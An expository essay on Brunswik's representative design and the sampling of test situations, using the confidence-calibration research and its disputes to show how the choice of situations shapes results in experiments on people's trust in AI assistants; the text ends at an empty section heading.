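# Sampling realistic situations when testing how people are affected by AI assistants

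## What representative design asks of an experiment

Representative design is a method for planning psychological experiments in which the researcher samples the situations participants will face from the environment the results should describe, much as a pollster samples voters from an electorate. The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed it between about 1941 and his death in 1955, mostly through experiments on how people judge the size and distance of things around them. Psychologists largely ignored the method at the time, and few have used it since.

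People now bring questions about their health, money and private lives to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and researchers run experiments to find out whether the answers help or harm them. Each experiment needs both participants and situations in which they use the assistant. A situation consists of the person's aim, the stakes, what the person knows, what the assistant says and what else is available. Researchers usually recruit participants with some care but write or pick the situations by convenience. If a thousand people all work through the same four medical questions, the experiment has sampled only four situations.

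### The double standard

Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, called this asymmetry a double standard and collected cases of it from research on whether people can judge intelligence from faces. In 1918 Pintner showed 63 judges photographs of 12 children. Twenty years later Estes showed 323 judges films of 15 students. The worst case was a newspaper report that a crowd had failed to tell a railroad president from a criminal when both sat on a stage, which is a sample of two faces regardless of the crowd's size.

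These researchers broke an ordinary rule of statistics. As Hammond (1998) explains in *Representative Design*, researchers may generalize only to the circumstances or objects they have sampled. Psychologists applied this rule to participants but forgot to apply it to what the participants were responding to. Even to participants they applied it loosely, though readers do at least know to ask who the participants were. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, point out that experimenters rarely draw participants at random from any population and more often take a group of students and assign them at random to conditions.

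Generality over people and generality over situations have separate margins of error. Brunswik calculated both for his own study of the halo effect, the tendency to think well of someone in one respect because one thinks well of them in another. In the study, 25 judges rated 46 photographs. When he averaged the judges' ratings first, two traits correlated at .62, with a standard error across photographs of .09. When he calculated each judge's correlation separately, the mean was .57, with a standard error across judges of .04. The .09 comes from the textbook formula (1 − r²)/√(N − 1), where r is the correlation and N is the number of photographs. With Pintner's 12 photographs, the error would double to about .19. Recruiting more judges would not reduce this error, because the formula does not include the number of judges. Brunswik also suspected that situations differ from one another more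 than people do. If so, the neglected sample of situations may be more important than the sample of people.

### What goes wrong in the standard experiment

Brunswik called the standard experiment systematic design. The experimenter picks one or a few factors, varies them according to a plan, and holds everything else constant or lets it vary at random. Experimenters value this design for its internal validity, which is how well a study shows that the factor they varied caused the effect. External validity is how far the causal finding holds for other people, situations, systems and outcomes. Experimenters usually put internal validity first, reasonably, because a weakly supported causal claim is not worth generalizing.

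Brunswik thought that systematic design could fail on both counts. His example was the Galton bar, a nineteenth-century device for testing how well people compare lengths. Both halves of the bar are the same distance from the eye, so the longer half always makes the longer image on the retina. Outdoors, the larger object often makes the smaller image, as when a bus is far away and a bicycle is close by. Because object length and image length correlate perfectly on the bar, the experimenter can't tell which one the person is responding to. Similarly, an experiment that compares a long chatbot answer that cites sources with a short one that cites none can't separate the effect of length from the effect of sources.

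The obvious fix is a factorial design, which crosses every level of one factor with every level of the others and so forces the correlations among them to zero. Brunswik describes an experiment on rats pulling strings that crossed five factors at three levels each, giving 243 combinations with one rat in each. Outside the laboratory, most things that matter are correlated to some degree, so a factorial design includes combinations that nobody meets, in the same numbers as common ones. When Brunswik and a colleague, Reiter, built schematic faces by crossing the height of the forehead, the spacing of the eyes and the positions of the nose and mouth, they had to leave out the faces that looked unreal. Hoffrage and Hertwig explain in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?* that each factor also remains tied to an indefinite number of others that the experimenter did not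 think to cross.

He did not want to abolish systematic experiments. In his view they are good at showing that something can happen, "at least under certain conditions," which is often all a researcher needs. They are worst at measuring how much each of several competing influences matters, because the result depends on the range and mix of conditions the experimenter chose. In one wartime example, military doctors tested recruits' depth perception by having them line up rods with almost no depth cues except those from using two eyes. The scores did not correlate appreciably with how well flyers judged depth in tasks such as landing an aircraft, where the available cues are almost entirely different. Hogarth (2005) makes a similar point about economists in *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics*, arguing that when they test theories with abstract tasks, the results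 logically generalize only to abstract realities.

Brunswik's alternative was to leave the variables as they naturally occur and separate them during the analysis with partial correlation (the correlation between two variables once the influence of a third has been removed). However, statistical separation works only for variables that somebody has measured, whereas random assignment also controls for those nobody has thought of.

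### The lens model

Brunswik cared about natural correlations because his theory of judgment depends on them. People can seldom observe the fact they need directly, so they infer it from visible signs, none of which is fully reliable. He drew this as a lens, with the fact scattering into several signs and the person gathering them back into a judgment.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. She can't see directly whether the answer is right, but she can use its confident tone, its detail about doses and the source it names as cues.

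A cue's validity is how well it predicts the hidden fact, which Brunswik measured as a correlation over many cases. If detailed answers are right more often than sketchy ones, detail has some validity. His student Seidner roughly estimated the validity of distance cues in magazine photographs. An object's height in the picture correlated with its real distance at about .6, and brightness at about .2. The number of things between two objects correlated with the depth separating them at about .4. The estimates were based on 75 instances from 12 pictures, and Brunswik expected them to change considerably.

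Cues also correlate with one another. Detailed answers, for example, may also tend to name sources. When one cue is missing, the woman can therefore rely on another that usually accompanies it. Brunswik called this substitution vicarious functioning and regarded it as the core of how people cope with an uncertain world. Substitution no longer works if an experiment removes the correlations among cues.

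Finally there is the judgment, in which she gives each cue some weight, and there is her achievement, the correlation between her judgments and the truth over a whole series of answers. Researchers in Brunswik's tradition usually estimate the weights by regression, treating the judgment as a weighted sum of the cues. On that assumption the arithmetic for two cues, both on a standard scale, is short:

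achievement = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂) / √(w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂r)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights she gives the cues, v₁ and v₂ are the cues' validities, and r is the correlation between the cues. Only the weights describe her, because the validities and the correlation depend on which answers she is judging.

Suppose detail and sources each have a validity of .4 and correlate with each other at .5, and she weighs them equally. Her achievement is then .46, which is modest but useful. Now suppose an experimenter builds a factorial test in which right and wrong advice appear equally often with much detail and with little, with sources and without. Both validities drop to zero, and so does her achievement, although she is judging exactly as before. The experimenter might well conclude that people cannot tell good health advice from bad, but nobody could have done so from those cues in that set of answers.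 The same test would be a good way to find out whether naming a source makes her more inclined to trust an answer, which is a question about her weights.

Representative design requires more than lifelike materials. In Dhami and colleagues' summary, the test cases should match the chosen population of cases in the number of cues, the cues' values and how often each occurs, the correlations among the cues, and the cues' validities.

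### One student, stopped at random

Brunswik tried the method in a study of size constancy published in 1944. Size constancy means that people see a car down the road as car-sized even though its image on the retina is tiny. For four weeks an experimenter accompanied a graduate student through her ordinary days at Berkeley, on the street, on campus, in the laboratory and at home. At random intervals the experimenter stopped her and asked which length in view was most conspicuous to her. Hoffrage and Hertwig imagine her pointing to a second-floor window and estimating it at three and a half feet. She also estimated how far away the object was and how large its image would be, judging the image as a painter might. The experimenter made separate estimates and then measured everything.

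Dhami and colleagues give the number of situations as 180. Brunswik's later account gives 174, of which he analyzed the 93 where the length being judged was at right angles to her line of sight. She judged the sizes of objects far better than the sizes of their images. Her estimates of actual size correlated with the measured sizes at about .99, while the correlation for image size was between .57 and .85 even when she was trying to judge it.

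The .99 should be read with care, because the largest thing she judged was about 100,000 times the size of the smallest, and over such a range individual mistakes barely lower a correlation. Brunswik noted that she was sometimes wrong by a factor of three or four. If she had judged only objects between one and two feet long in a laboratory, the correlation would probably have been much lower. Brunswik would have answered that her surroundings contain that wide range of sizes, so a study of how well she copes with them should include it.

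Two other results could not have come from a systematic experiment. The first is the correlation between an object's size and the size of its image, which was .70 across the 93 situations but only .14 among the 59 objects longer than ten centimeters. The Galton bar fixes this correlation at 1, and a factorial grid at 0. The second concerns the textbook illusion that a vertical line looks longer than a horizontal line of equal length. Brunswik found no sign of it in the student's surroundings. If anything, there was a slight trend the other way, though with 25 verticals and 57 horizontals he could not be sure. Weber's law, that the error in judging a length grows in proportion to the length, did hold.

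The study had only one participant. The experimenter's own estimates were about as accurate as hers, which is some reassurance, though not much, that she wasn't unusual. Brunswik allowed that his sample of situations might "not be perfectly representative of 'life'" but thought it more varied than anything a laboratory could offer. Hoffrage and Hertwig contrast this with a vision laboratory in the 1980s where one of them, as an undergraduate, sat with his chin on a rest and looked through two holes into a dark box, comparing white squares for half an hour.

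### Three ways to get a sample, and what they cost

Brunswik preferred to sample situations at random from a defined population, and stopping someone at random times is one way to do this. Researchers call that population the reference class. Deciding which situations belong in it is a hard problem that Brunswik never solved. The unit sampled also matters. Sampling moments gives more weight to activities that take up more of a person's time, while sampling individual decisions or chatbot conversations would produce a different mix of situations.

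Brunswik called his second route canvassing. The researcher covers the environment informally, by filling quotas, taking some cases from each of several categories, or using what is at hand. Statisticians now call this non-probability sampling. Brunswik thought it gave only a "primitive type of coverage," yet he relied on it for much of his 1956 book. Most attempts to make a test of an AI assistant more varied would count as canvassing. The third route is to include every situation in the population, which he recognized might be infeasible.

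Brunswik acknowledged the method's difficulties. The 1944 study took "an almost inordinate amount of working time" for one student and one kind of judgment. He wrote that the method in its full scope would need coordinated projects on a scale unknown in experimental psychology, and new mathematics to evaluate them. He expected hybrids of systematic and representative design to become more common, and his own work moved in that direction. He later used photographs in place of real scenes, and Hochberg objected that still pictures remove the cues people get from movement and that Brunswik had not chosen the pictures at random. Hammond, a former student of Brunswik's, later relaxed the requirement so that researchers could meet it with constructed cases.

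### Two meanings of "ecological validity"

Brunswik used "ecological validity" to mean the validity of a cue, but almost nobody uses it that way now. In current psychology, an experiment is "ecologically valid" if it resembles the real world or its results apply there. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines the term roughly this way and gives the example of studying children's aggression during free play in a school yard.

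Hammond considered the change a corruption because it took Brunswik's term for the validity of a cue and applied it to a garbled version of another of his ideas, representative design. Araújo, Davids and Passos (2007) found the same confusion in an article that used "ecological validity" in discussing how a driving simulator replicated natural driving. In *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) list researchers who attribute ecological validity to stimuli, tasks, settings, results, theories and data, generally without saying how they established it. Holleman and colleagues advise dropping the talk of the "real world" and naming the particular context one wants to know about.

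There is a case for accepting the newer sense of the term. The encyclopedia entry observes that terms change and that this is not bad in itself. In *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”* (2021), Kihlstrom goes further. He credits the newer sense to the psychologist Martin Orne and argues that both uses are legitimate because the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment. The ibuprofen example supports half of this argument, since it shows that cue validities shape what a test measures. But people who praise an experiment for its ecological validity have rarely computed any cue validities, and they usually mean that the experiment looks lifelike.

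A test can look lifelike and still be unrepresentative. Suppose participants in a study use a real chatbot in its ordinary window, on their own phones at home, but the researchers have arranged for half the answers to be dangerously wrong, when in ordinary use one in fifty is. A participant who trusts the chatbot will look reckless in the study, though the same trust may be sensible in ordinary use. Conversely, a printed list of exchanges, drawn at random from what people really asked and were told, looks nothing like using a chatbot but may reproduce the frequencies and correlations that matter. "Cue validity" is the safer name for Brunswik's correlation, and "realistic" is adequate for looking lifelike.

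### What a situation consists of when people use an AI assistant

Brunswik treated a situation as a set of conditions, either momentary or extended over time to include causes and effects. He also defined it relative to a person. His 1944 study concerned the sizes of things someone was attending to, rather than physical objects in general. By that standard, the text of a question typed into a chatbot is only part of a situation.

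The person's aim is another part of the situation, and the text may not reveal it. "Is this mole dangerous?" can come from someone deciding whether to see a doctor, someone who has already seen one and wants reassurance, or a student with homework. The stakes depend on what happens if the answer is wrong and whether the person can undo it. The situation also includes what the person knows about the subject, what they have learned to expect from the assistant, and whether they realize which details of their own case to mention.

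What the assistant says covers both whether the answer is right and the cues that come with it: tone, detail, sources, and anything said earlier in the conversation. These properties change whenever the company releases a new version of the assistant, so a sample of answers goes out of date faster than a sample of windows and street signs. The last part is what else the person can turn to, such as a search engine, a pharmacist, a friend who is a nurse, or time to think before acting.

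In ordinary use these parts vary together. Someone with a lot at stake may be more likely to check the answer elsewhere, and someone who knows little about medicine may ask vaguer questions and get vaguer replies. An experimenter who gives a frightening medical question to a calm participant, allows ten minutes and forbids other sources has created a combination of aim, stakes, knowledge and alternatives. The experimenter would have to find out how often that combination occurs outside the experiment.

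## Evidence from psychology that the choice of test items changes the result

Brunswik's argument for sampling situations was theoretical. Dhami and colleagues point out that he had no study showing that representative and systematic designs gave different results. Better evidence came decades after his death, mostly from research on how accurately people judge their own knowledge.

### Overconfidence and the sizes of cities

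In a typical confidence experiment, people answer questions with two options, such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more people. After each answer they state how sure they are, from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certain). Overconfidence is their mean confidence minus the percentage of questions they answer correctly. Psychologists repeatedly found overconfidence in the 1970s and 1980s. Rewards and warnings hardly reduced it, and many psychologists took it for a stable defect of human judgment.

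Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, suspected that the choice of questions affected the results of confidence studies. They knew of no such study that used a random sample from a defined population of questions, so they ran one. They drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and paired each with every other, which gave 300 questions about which city was larger. Eighty students at the University of Konstanz answered these along with 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first.

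On the city questions, the students were right 71.7% of the time and their mean confidence was 70.8%. On the general-knowledge questions, they were right 52.9% of the time and their mean confidence was 66.7%, so they were overconfident by 13.8 points. Confidence on the city questions matched accuracy well on average, but less well at the extremes. When students said they were certain, they were wrong about one time in eleven on the city questions and more than one time in four on the general-knowledge questions.

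Gigerenzer and colleagues explained the difference with a version of Brunswik's lens model. Someone who doesn't know which of two cities is larger looks for a cue, such as whether a city has a team in the top soccer league. When only one city in a pair had such a team, it was the larger one 91% of the time. A person who has learned this pattern will choose the city with the team and feel about 90% sure. That confidence is justified if the cue is right as often in the test as it is among pairs of cities in general.

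People who write quizzes prefer questions with surprising answers. Almost everyone wrongly says that New York is farther north than Rome, presumably because New York has colder winters. The same reasoning gives the right answer for Berlin and Rome, but few quiz writers would ask about those two. A set of questions selected this way therefore contains too many cases in which a usually reliable cue gives the wrong answer. For example, someone might be 90% sure that a city with a soccer team is larger than a city without one. If the larger city lacked a team in half the questions that paired two such cities, that person would still feel 90% sure but would be right half the time.

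After every 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had got right. On average, their estimates were too low by about one question in 50 on the general-knowledge set and about nine on the city questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues compare this to a wine taster whose friend sometimes tests him with an untypical bottle. The taster can have good reason to be confident about each wine and still expect to get a few wrong. Students know from experience that quizzes are tricky, and they seem to use this knowledge when they estimate a total but not when they judge a single answer. The students in the study looked overconfident, accurate or too modest depending on how the researchers had chosen the questions and which kind of estimate they asked for.

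In a second experiment, with 97 new students and a new random draw of 21 cities, overconfidence was about 2 to 4 points on the city questions and 14 to 16 on the other questions. Random sampling removed most of the overconfidence in this experiment but probably not all of it, because the higher of the two city figures, 3.7 points, is three standard errors above zero.

### The objection that selected questions are merely harder

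Psychologists already knew about the hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence grows as questions get harder and turns into underconfidence when they are easy. In 1992 Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected that this effect could explain the whole result, since the students had found the general-knowledge questions much harder than the city questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues had picked out 50 city questions that matched the general-knowledge questions in difficulty, and these produced the same overconfidence. That showed that cities were not special as a subject, but it didn't answer the objection, because Griffin and Tversky would expect overconfidence on any hard set of questions.

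Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, answered the objection by comparing 95 data sets that used selected questions with 35 that used questions drawn at random from a defined population. Selecting the questions apparently lowered people's accuracy but not their confidence. Mean confidence was 73% in both groups, but people were right 64% of the time on selected questions and 72% on random ones, so they were overconfident by 9 points on selected questions and 1 point on random ones.

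Juslin and colleagues then matched the 12 random sets that had fewer than 70% correct answers with 29 selected sets that were just as hard. Overconfidence was 5 points in the random sets and 10 in the selected ones. Matching for difficulty reduced the gap from 8 points to 5, so difficulty explains some of the original gap but not all. People were still somewhat overconfident on hard questions that nobody had selected to mislead them.

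Juslin and colleagues argued that much of the hard-easy effect comes from how researchers measure it. The confidence scale starts at 50%, so people who get half the questions right can err only by being too confident. Overconfidence is also calculated as confidence minus percentage correct, so a few unlucky questions in a set lower the percentage correct and raise overconfidence by the same amount, even if the people haven't changed. When they corrected their own laboratory's random sets for both problems, the slope relating overconfidence to percentage correct shrank from −.63 to −.20, with a margin of error of .27. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, later derived mathematically when the effect should occur and concluded that all types of judges show it in almost all realistic cases. If he is right, researchers can learn very little from the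 effect about why people are overconfident.

The 130 data sets came from studies that differed in many other ways, and Juslin and colleagues advised caution about inferring cause and effect. A cleaner test would use random sampling throughout and vary only the difficulty. *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic* (Hoffrage, 2011) reports two attempts at this from around 1990. The first failed because German students were as good at comparing American cities (76.0% right) as German ones (75.7%). In the second, 100 students compared pairs of famous people from a list of 286. They were right 57.1% of the time about who had lived longer and 73.5% of the time about who was born earlier. Overconfidence was 5.2 points on the hard questions and 3.3 on the easy ones, so a 16-point difference in difficulty changed overconfidence by only about 2 points. In the 1991 experiment,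 a 19-point difference in difficulty, combined with the selection of questions, went with a change of nearly 15 points.

### Hindsight bias, pigs and bail

The choice of questions also matters for hindsight bias, people's tendency to believe, once they know an answer, that they would have got it right. In *The Importance of Item Selection in “Knew‐It‐All‐Along” Studies of General Knowledge*, Winman (1997) told people the answer to questions such as whether Egypt or Bulgaria has the higher life expectancy, then asked which country they would have chosen without being told. Dhami and colleagues report that 42% of the selected questions produced the bias, compared with 29% of the questions about randomly drawn countries. Fourteen of 20 people were more accurate in hindsight than in foresight on the selected questions, compared with three of 20 on the random ones.

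The evidence is weaker for judgments in which people combine many pieces of information. Researchers study these with a method called policy capturing, in which they give a person a series of cases, each described by several cues, and use regression to estimate how heavily the person relies on each cue. If the choice of cases matters, the same person should appear to weigh the cues differently with different sets of cases.

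In 1978 Phelps and Shanteau asked seven livestock experts to rate the breeding quality of 64 hypothetical pigs, described on paper by a near-factorial mix of 11 features. Two months later the same experts rated eight pigs in photographs. They appeared to use between nine and 11 features for the described pigs and fewer than three for the photographed ones, probably because a pig's good features tend to occur together, so an expert who has looked at two or three has little need for the others. But a regression on eight pigs can hardly identify nine separate features, however many the experts used, and correlated features would be hard to tell apart even with more pigs.

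Dhami and colleagues found eight other comparisons. Including the pig study, six of the nine found that policies differed between representative and unrepresentative cases, and three did not. When San Diego judges set bail in invented cases, three cues had a statistically significant influence, but only one did when researchers watched some of the same judges in court. In contrast, 19 arbitrators gave the main considerations the same order of importance in invented disputes over police pay as in real disputes over teachers' pay. A study of shopping centers also reported no difference, because the same feature counted most in both conditions. Yet four features were significant with invented centers and ten with real ones, the reverse of the pattern for the pigs and the judges. In a study of car buying, the weights of two cues changed, but the policies from both conditions predicted the students'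 ratings of further cars equally well. Dhami and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from these studies, which seems right given how much the methods varied.

There would be more evidence if the researchers who professed to follow Brunswik had used his method, representative design, more often. Dhami and colleagues coded 143 policy-capturing studies and classed 74 as neo-Brunswikian because they cited Brunswik or his successors. Researchers in this tradition had described their commitment to representative design as explicit and enthusiastic, but they used real cases in only 32 of the 74 studies. They made a serious effort in those 32, with a median of 51 cases and 26 participants, but in over a third of them they did not report how they had chosen the cases.

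In the other 42 studies, neo-Brunswikian researchers invented the cases. In 79% of these, they combined the cues factorially, which removes the natural correlations between cues, and they never screened out unrealistic combinations. Only three of the 42 studies used representative combinations, compared with seven of 56 by researchers outside the tradition. Dhami and colleagues suggest that representative combinations were rare because finding out how cues are distributed in the real task takes a lot of work, and because regression gives clearer estimates when the cues are few and uncorrelated. Some leading neo-Brunswikians had recommended designing studies that way.

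### Random sampling from which class?

Random sampling requires a reference class, and Hoffrage and Hertwig use six imaginary objects to show how much can depend on which objects it includes. The objects can be thought of as cities, named A to F from largest to smallest. The cue is whether a city has an airport, and only A and C do. The cue can decide a pair only if exactly one of the two cities has an airport, and that city is then inferred to be the larger one.

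| Cities in the class | Pairs the cue can decide | Correct | Cue validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to F | 8 | 7 | 7/8 |
| A to E | 6 | 5 | 5/6 |
| A to D | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| A to C | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The cue fails only on the pair B and C, where the smaller city has the airport. Removing F takes away two correct inferences, A over F and C over F, but leaves the failure in place. Removing E and then D does the same. Removing C as well eliminates the failure and raises the validity to 1. Suppose someone who had learned the cue's validity from all six cities is tested on the largest three. On the two pairs the cue can decide, this person would be 87.5% confident but right half the time, and so overconfident by 37.5 percentage points, although nobody had selected those pairs to mislead.

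The results are similar for real cities. Hoffrage and Hertwig calculated the validity of 12 cues for German cities above four different population thresholds. The soccer cue was 90% valid among cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and 65% valid among those with more than 300,000. The validity of having an intercity train station fell from 77% to 0%, which means that among the 16 largest cities, whenever only one city in a pair had a station, the other was larger. Gigerenzer and colleagues had chosen the 100,000 threshold in 1991 because it was a salient round number, without knowing that the validities depended on it.

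Hoffrage tested whether the boundary of the class changes how overconfident people appear. Students in Salzburg compared American cities drawn at random from either the 75 largest or the 32 largest. With the large class, they were right 72.3% of the time and 70.7% confident, so they were slightly underconfident (−1.6 points). With the small class, they were right 61.5% of the time and 73.6% confident, so they were overconfident by 12.1 points. That is nearly as much as the selected questions produced in 1991, even though Hoffrage drew these cities at random. Each group had only ten students, but the pattern was the same in four more groups of ten, in which Hoffrage controlled how often students would recognize just one city of a pair. In those groups, overconfidence was between −2.0 and 0.3 points for the large class and between 9.4 and 9.9 points for the small one.

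Many of the students seem to have relied on whether they had heard of a city. This works well when the class includes many obscure cities, most of which are small. It works less well among the 32 largest, whose populations are also closer together. The students did not allow for this. They had heard of more of these 32 cities and felt more confident about them. Hoffrage, who helped develop the 1991 theory, acknowledged that this result challenges it, because the theory had predicted that overconfidence would disappear with random sampling from a defined class.

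No rule determines the right class to sample from. A random sample of the 83 largest German cities is a biased sample of the 500 largest and also of the ten largest. Life insurers have the same difficulty when they estimate a customer's chance of dying within ten years, because the answer depends on whether they group customers by age, job, diet or some combination. Hoffrage and Hertwig admit that they have no solution in principle, but they offer some practical ones. A researcher can choose a class that is small and complete, such as all African states, or build an artificial environment and control what participants learn about it. A researcher can also measure how often people meet each kind of case. Germans probably have to think about Frankfurt more often than about Zeulenroda, so a sample that gives every town an equal chance doesn't match their experience. Brunswik stopped a person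 at random moments to sample the situations that person actually encountered, but the result applies only to that person's life.

Studies of whether people trust AI assistants too much have the same structure as the confidence experiments, since researchers compare how far people trust a set of answers with how many of them are right. Drawing the answers at random from real conversations would keep the assistant's mistakes in their usual proportion, but the researchers would still have to specify which conversations. A person may trust an assistant about as much as its accuracy warrants across all the health questions people ask, but far too much on questions about rare drug interactions, just as the Salzburg students were well calibrated on 75 cities and overconfident on 32. Too much trust on the harder questions would be dangerous, and worth measuring as long as nobody reports it as true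 of health questions in general. The form of the question may matter as well. People who trust each answer too much when they judge it singly might, like the students in Konstanz, estimate fairly accurately how many of the last 50 were right.

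## Disputes over how test situations should be chosen and how many are needed

Researchers who depart from Brunswik's rule of random sampling usually either think the rule is right but impractical, or want to know something that a random sample of situations is bad at revealing, such as whether a rare disaster is possible or what causes a known effect. Psychologists discuss much of this under the name "stimulus sampling". A stimulus is whatever a participant responds to, such as a photograph, a pair of cities or a written scenario.

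### Rebuilding the environment in the laboratory

Hammond asked of representative design, "Can it be done?" He proposed that researchers build cases in the laboratory and give their cues the same statistical properties as in the environment. As Dhami and colleagues explain, he called this formal situational sampling. He called Brunswik's version, in which the researcher takes cases from the environment itself, substantive situational sampling.

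In 1987 Hammond and three colleagues asked 21 expert highway engineers to judge how safe 40 highways were. The right answer for each highway was its accident rate per mile traveled, averaged over seven years. Highway safety experts named ten features that matter, such as lane width. The researchers took data on eight of them from highway department records and measured the other two from videotapes of the roads. They could then present the same highways as filmstrips, bar graphs or formulas and see whether the format changed how the engineers thought. The main attraction of Hammond's rule is that it let the engineers judge a realistic mixture of roads while the researchers still controlled the format.

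A researcher could do the same for an AI assistant by measuring how often it is wrong in a sample of real answers, and how often its wrong answers name a source, then writing test answers in those proportions. This requires knowing the proportions first. The highway department had kept records, but for cases where there are none, one of Hammond's successors suggested asking participants what they think the correlations are. The test would then reflect the environment as participants imagine it. If they wrongly believe that confident answers are usually right, a test built from their beliefs would never expose the mistake.

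Building cases this way also preserves only the features someone thought to list. Experienced participants may notice that something they normally rely on is missing and stop judging as they normally would. The psychologist Berndt Brehmer added that formal sampling was "no easy road to success," because there are so many possible combinations of cues that a researcher must already know which combinations are important. If "important" means that they occur in life, the researcher must again choose a reference class.

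### Mapping every experiment that could be run

In 2022, Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues argued that social scientists run experiments one at a time, each under its own mix of conditions, so nobody can compare or combine the results. They proposed integrative experiment design, in which researchers list the dimensions along which experiments on a topic can differ, treat each combination as a point in a "design space," and run experiments at many points. For studies of AI assistants, the dimensions might be the stakes, the person's knowledge, whether the answer is right, how long it is, whether it names a source, and whether the person can search elsewhere. With three levels of each, the space has 729 points.

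If one laboratory finds that people trust assistants too much and another finds that they don't, the two may have tested different situations, one with high stakes and no search engine and the other with low stakes and plenty of time. Two isolated experiments can't show this, but testing across the whole range of situations would.

In the commentary *Representative design: A realistic alternative to (systematic) integrative design*, Holleman, Dhami and colleagues object that nobody knows which points in the design space occur in real life, and that many will be rare and some impossible. Almaatouq and colleagues had praised a project that sampled possible gambles much more densely than earlier experiments on risky choice. Holleman, Dhami and colleagues reply that the project didn't establish whether people ever face gambles like those. They would first define the class of situations, then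 run a representative experiment, and only then alter particular features to see what changes.

The map could still be useful for estimating what happens in real life. If someone measures how often each combination occurs, a researcher can average the results using those frequencies as weights, and recalculate the average when the frequencies change. This matters for AI assistants, whose answers change with every new version. But measuring the frequencies is the laborious part of representative design, and a larger map doesn't reduce that work. Representative design also still requires a choice of what to include, although Holleman, Dhami and colleagues suggest it can avoid one. The researcher no longer has to pick the dimensions of a design space, but still has to pick a reference class, and that choice alone moved the Salzburg students from slight underconfidence to marked overconfidence.

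Another commentary, *Sampling complex social and behavioral phenomena* (2024), concerns where the dimensions come from. Almaatouq and colleagues expected to find them mostly by reviewing past experiments, but past experiments are a biased sample. For years, psychologists studying risky choice gave people written summaries of the odds. When later researchers let people learn the odds by trying the options, their choices could be very different. Someone building a design space from the earlier studies would have had no reason to include how people learn the odds as a dimension.

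The commentary recommends sampling the phenomenon directly, as Brunswik did with his student, and using theory to rule out implausible regions of the space. It also recommends repeating the experiment at each point, because otherwise a researcher may mistake random error, or the effect of one laboratory's habits, for a real difference between two points.

### Deliberately choosing the situations that matter

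Mats Björkman suggested in 1969 that psychologists should aim for "ecological relevance" instead of representativeness, using samples "biased towards those aspects which are considered important" for coping with the real world. Dhami and colleagues think this dilutes representative design, and they are right if the goal is to measure how people usually fare.

But a proportional sample can easily miss rare, severe harms. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves someone who could die if they follow a wrong answer. A random sample of 200 conversations has an 82% chance of containing none. The researcher would need about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and a single case would reveal little about how people behave in such situations. A researcher who deliberately collects 100 such conversations can study the behavior properly, then weight them by their real frequency if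 it is known.

Which situations are "considered important" depends on who is choosing them. A team worried about suicide will collect conversations about suicide, and may never look at the much larger number of people who skip a blood-pressure tablet. Participants who see one dangerous answer after another may also start checking everything, and so appear more careful than they would be at home. Giving each participant one dangerous case among several ordinary ones should reduce this problem, but it requires many more participants.

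Researchers who over-sample can at least say so. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) describes a method for testing products on simulated users, in which researchers choose a sampling strategy to suit the study's purpose. One strategy sets the proportions from data on real people. Another, "stress-test" sampling, increases the share of simulated people who have trouble affording care, getting access to it or understanding health information. These strategies sample people rather than situations, but labelling samples of situations in the same way would help readers interpret a high rate of harm.

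### Experiments that are artificial on purpose

In a 1983 article in *American Psychologist*, Douglas Mook defended experiments that resemble nothing in ordinary life. Critics object that the results of such experiments don't generalize, and Mook answered that experimenters often don't intend to generalize. They may be testing a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, or showing that something can happen, even if it rarely does.

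One theory is that people trust detailed answers because they read detail as a sign of effort. It predicts that they will trust a detailed answer less after learning that a machine produced it in half a second. A researcher can test this with an odd task that nobody would meet in everyday life. If the prediction fails, that counts against the theory, and the oddness of the task does little to excuse the failure unless the theory was only about ordinary tasks.

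Mook also argued that artificial conditions can sometimes strengthen a generalization. Suppose participants follow bad advice from a chatbot even though the researchers have told them that the chatbot is wrong half the time, paid them for correct answers and given them a search engine. The finding is more worrying because these conditions should have made participants less likely to follow bad advice, and few people at home have so much protection.

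In *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics*, Hogarth accepts abstract experiments as a first step but thinks researchers often stop there. As a warning, he cites early memory research, in which people memorized nonsense syllables such as DAX and ZUC. The experiments showed that memory has measurable limits. But someone who retells a good story remembers the characters, the order of events and the ending, and rebuilds the rest from the story's meaning. Nonsense syllables have no meaning to build from, and Hogarth says they misled researchers for years.

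An abstract task can also lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about a theory. In a puzzle by Peter Wason, people see four cards showing A, B, 4 and 7, and must say which ones to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most choose A and 4, or A alone, but the right answer is A and 7. Yet people have little difficulty with the same logic when deciding which drinkers in a bar to check for being under age. A psychologist who had used only the cards might have concluded that people can't test a rule.

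*Unjustified generalization* makes a related argument about stereotype threat, the idea that people score worse on a test when they fear confirming a stereotype about their group. Even if one laboratory version of the effect were large and replicated every time, researchers would still need to show that it captures what happens in real examinations before using it to explain real gaps in scores.

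Mook could agree with nearly all of this, since he was defending experiments that researchers don't generalize from. Problems arise when the researchers, or people who cite them, do generalize. A study showing that a chatbot can talk someone out of seeing a doctor is valuable however often this happens, but it doesn't support the headline that chatbots are keeping people away from doctors.

### When one example stands for a whole category

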